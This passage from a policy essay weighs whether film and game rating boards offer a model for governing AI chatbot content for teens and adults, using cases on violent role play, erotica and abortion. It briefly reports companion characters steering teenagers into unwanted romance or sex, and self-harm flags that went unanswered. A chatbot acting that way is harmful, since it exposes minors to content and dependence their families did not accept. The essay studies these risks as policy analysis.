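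Parents will learn less from this law than they would have from the board. AB 1064 would have put audit summaries in a public registry. SB 1119 also requires independent audits, but according to the official digest, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), the attorney general can obtain a report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Earlier drafts required the attorney general to publish a yearly report on the audits, but the final digest does not mention one.

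OpenAI urged the governor to sign SB 1119. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119* (2026) says the law combines robust protections with continued access to AI tools. The law restored families' right to sue, which the joint ballot measure had left out, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence that the law requires little of the company. The audits are confidential, which is a better reason to doubt the law.

### Ratings that already exist and ratings for characters

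Common Sense Media, long known for its reviews of films and games, has also rated AI products since 2023. Its reviewers test a product and publish a risk level with their reasons. In April 2025 it rated companion apps such as Character.AI an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. Developers don't have to submit anything, so they can't avoid a bad rating by refusing to take part. But Common Sense Media can't demand a company's internal data or keep an app out of a store. It also campaigned for a ballot measure alongside OpenAI, whose products it rates. CARA's rules would not allow an individual rater to have such a relationship.

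Some parents and experts have suggested rating individual chatbot characters like films or games. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology excerpts from young people's real conversations on Character.AI. Participants also suggested a card for each character disclosing its age, values and likely behavior. With so few participants, the study can't show how many parents want this. A card would also be useful only if it predicted the character's behavior accurately, and users have already reported characters that turned romantic without prompting.

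Parents and experts in the study judged risk differently. Parents tended to call a conversation high risk as soon as suicide or flirtation came up, while the experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. A panel of parents might therefore give a strict rating to a character that responded well to one mention of suicide. A panel of experts would need a long record of conversations, which a new character doesn't have.

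### Objections to content limits and age checks

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) makes a broad case against restricting what chatbots may tell minors. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026. It argues that governments will probably violate the First Amendment if they decide which content harms children, and that companies forced to decide under threat of a lawsuit will block too much, including useful conversations about mental health or sexuality. Reasonable people also disagree about whether a conversation about sexual orientation is a "sexual conversation", or whether one about a war is "violent".

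Supporters of a rating body could reply that film boards settle such questions every week, and that a published answer at least gives people something to dispute. This reply works well for ratings that parents can ignore, but less well for rules that a state enforces. American courts have rejected several laws that impose such rules.

ITIF also opposes age checks for all users, because identity documents reveal who somebody is and some adults don't have them. It would rather let parents set a "child flag" once on a device, which apps with age-restricted content would have to follow. SB 1119 similarly relies on an age signal from the device or app store. The two proposals differ on what happens when parents do nothing. ITIF's flag is optional, so a child whose parents never set it would get the adult version.

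ITIF says that most users ignore warning labels, just as they click through cookie banners. That may be true of a notice inside a chat, but a rating reaches a parent before the child starts, and a phone can act on it automatically. The harder problem is the rating's accuracy, as the Texas family learned after their phone settings let Character.AI through.

ITIF would rely on parental controls, digital literacy and shared industry standards, along with a few targeted laws. Burtell and Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, argue that the voluntary approach has failed. They note that OpenAI's system flagged more than 300 of Adam Raine's messages as self-harm content, but according to his family's complaint, his parents received no notification. They would require companies to publish quarterly reports on the risks to minors they have found, the safeguards they use and how well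 those safeguards work.

Parents would then set the limits themselves, for example by typing that a child's conversations should stay within "PG-13-like" content. The model would have to guess what each parent meant. The proposal for quarterly figures is stronger because any rating body would need them. An outside panel can't estimate how often a safeguard fails among millions of teenagers without data from the company.

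### A 15-year-old's violent romance

Suppose a 15-year-old has spent three weeks writing a story with a general chatbot. The heroine is in love with a young smuggler, and the next chapter is the one in which he kills a rival and she forgives him. The chapter contains no sex. If it were a scene in a film or game, the four boards would handle it as follows:

| Board | Who would decide | On what criteria | Reasons given | Who could appeal |
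|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARA | A panel of parents | What most American parents would think suitable | A descriptor | The producer or distributor, for a milder rating only |
| ESRB | Trained raters, or a questionnaire for online-only games | Category definitions and ratings of similar games | Descriptors, and a summary for boxed games | Nobody under its current published process, though the publisher can revise the game |
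| PEGI | A questionnaire, then an administrator | The kind of violence shown, whatever its context | Descriptors, and a short explanation if somebody disputes the rating | The publisher; consumers can complain |
| BBFC | Compliance officers | How intense and bloody the violence is, and its context | Short and long content notes | The company; for cinema films, anyone can ask the local council |

The boards could easily disagree about this reader. A BBFC 15 would admit the teenager, a PEGI 16 would exclude them, and a CARA R would require a parent to accompany them. OpenAI's single default for teenagers also has to suit 13-year-olds, so separate limits for two or three age bands would fit this reader better. A developer could also consider, as the BBFC does, whether the chapter makes the killing look horrifying or romantic.

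If the chatbot says it has toned the chapter down, a complaints procedure like PEGI's would let the teenager ask for a looser rule and a parent ask for a stricter one.

The boards have no answer for a role play in which the teenager writes the heroine's lines and the chatbot replies as the smuggler. OpenAI's rules for teenagers and SB 1119 both target this kind of romantic role play. The problem need not arise if the model narrates the same love story in the third person, but a user can switch between the two forms in a single message. The boards don't face this with films, which cannot start addressing a viewer by name.

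The boards also rate a work once, but role play with a chatbot has no fixed ending. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as relevant to teenagers. Some users described role play that drifted into romance or sex they didn't want. A rating given in the first week would miss that. It would also miss the dependence that worried Yu and colleagues' experts, because that builds up with repeated use, which a board has no reason to consider when it rates a film.

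### Explicit fiction for an adult

An adult asks for a sexually explicit story about two consenting adults. Each board has a category for explicit material: NC-17 at CARA, Adults Only at the ESRB, 18 at PEGI, and 18 or R18 at the BBFC. Raters would apply their usual criteria, give their usual reasons and leave adults free to watch or play the material, although some shops, cinemas and console makers might not carry it. None of the four boards rates novels, so bookshops can sell the closest equivalent to this story, an explicit novel, without a rating.

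In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. After criticism, he wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and wanted to draw boundaries as society does with R-rated films.

The comparison supports Altman's point that adults and children can have different rules. But children can see an R-rated film with a parent, so NC-17 would have been closer to what he was proposing. More importantly, studios don't rate their own films, whereas Altman was describing a boundary that OpenAI would set, apply and change by itself.

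OpenAI postponed the "adult mode" to the first quarter of 2026 and then delayed it again. The Wall Street Journal reported that members of OpenAI's council on well-being had objected to the plan. In late March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. Users who wanted the feature had nowhere to appeal, and neither did people who thought it reckless when Altman announced it.

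A film distributor can appeal against an NC-17 rating, but nobody can appeal against a studio's decision not to make an erotic film. An AI developer that declines to write erotica is in much the same position as the studio. A rating body could rule that explicit fiction is acceptable for adults, but it couldn't make any company offer it. The case for a right of appeal would be stronger if the few leading developers all refused, since users would then have few alternatives.

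A body could still help with the conditions by requiring that characters be adults and consent, as the BBFC does for R18, and by testing the age checks. ITIF cites a positive rate of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds at Yoti, a large age-estimation service. If that means the software correctly treats 99.3% of them as minors, about 7,000 in every million would still pass as adults. A company would have to say whether it accepts that error rate, and a parent and a novelist might reasonably disagree about it.

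Rules meant for children can also affect what developers offer adults. Common Sense Media's original ballot measure would have barred minors from chatbots capable of erotic talk. If courts had read "capable" broadly, a developer that offered erotica to adults might have had to keep teenagers off the same model entirely.

### Which side is right on abortion

A user asks a chatbot which side is right on abortion, a question no film or game board would try to answer. CARA says it doesn't aim to prescribe values, and under its rules a mature theme can't by itself raise a film's rating above PG-13. Two documentaries that argue for opposite sides could therefore get the same rating and a similar descriptor, and their distributors could appeal only the rating.

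The Hays Code's treatment of anti-Nazi films showed why that restraint is worth copying. But a board can rate a documentary without commenting on its argument, while a model asked this question has to respond, even if only to decline to choose.

The boards' ways of reaching a decision also work badly for abortion. A majority standard would give one answer in Texas and perhaps another in California. Experts could correct a false claim about medical risks but couldn't settle the moral status of a fetus. Requiring every group to agree, as in ProMarket's forestry example, would probably produce no position.

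A developer could base its default on that lack of agreement. OpenAI's Model Spec makes objectivity the default and lets users request a one-sided case. Even if each side would prefer the model to agree with it, people on both sides could accept that a company shouldn't use a popular product to press its own view on abortion, which makes this a relevant reason in Daniels and Sabin's terms.

Anyone on either side of an issue who suspects bias should be able to complain. A reviewer could then ask the model 100 times for the best argument against abortion and 100 times for the best argument for abortion rights, and people who hold each view could say whether the answers make the strongest case for their position. This test is much easier than looking for a one-in-a-million failure, because a bias that matters should show up in a few hundred answers.

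Two problems would remain. People who believe that abortion kills a child may think it wrong to treat the matter as open, and so may people who believe that banning it violates women's basic rights. A body could point to its fair procedure to explain its neutrality to them, but that wouldn't show that neutrality is correct. The body would also need a rule for deciding which questions deserve a balanced answer, and no rating board has one it could adopt. Abortion probably does and evolution doesn't, but the AI judges' disagreement about the homeschool science curriculum shows how hard such a rule is to apply.

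Parents in Yu and colleagues' study worried about AI companions promoting values that conflict with their family's on subjects such as sexual identity and politics. A parent might want a 14-year-old to hear only the family's view of abortion. A film board can leave that choice to the parent, but an AI developer has to decide whether to build a setting that restricts the companion to that view.

### Which features help in each case

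Publishing criteria and reasons would help in all three cases and cost developers little. An outside audit would cost more, but it is the only one of these features that would show whether the model behaves as the developer says it does.

| Feature | Violent romance at 15 | Explicit fiction for an adult | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent raters | Yes: they can set limits by age without gaining from longer chats | Little: the company can still decline to offer it | Little: they can correct facts but not pick a side |
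| Public criteria | Yes: families can see what changes between 13 and 17 | Yes: adults know what they can ask for | Yes: users can see which questions get a balanced answer |
| Published reasons | Yes: they separate concern about violence from concern about romance with a chatbot | Yes: they show whether the objection is moral, legal or commercial | Yes: both sides can check whether the reason is partisan |
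| Two-way appeals | Yes: a teenager can ask for less restriction and a parent for more | Only if the reviewer can question the policy itself | Yes: either side can report bias |
| Public consultation | Yes, on borderline scenes | Some: it shows what adults want, but OpenAI put off a similar proposal from its own exercise | Little on the question itself, more on whether answers seem fair |
| Outside audit | Yes, if it covers long conversations | Yes, for the age checks | Yes, by comparing matched requests |
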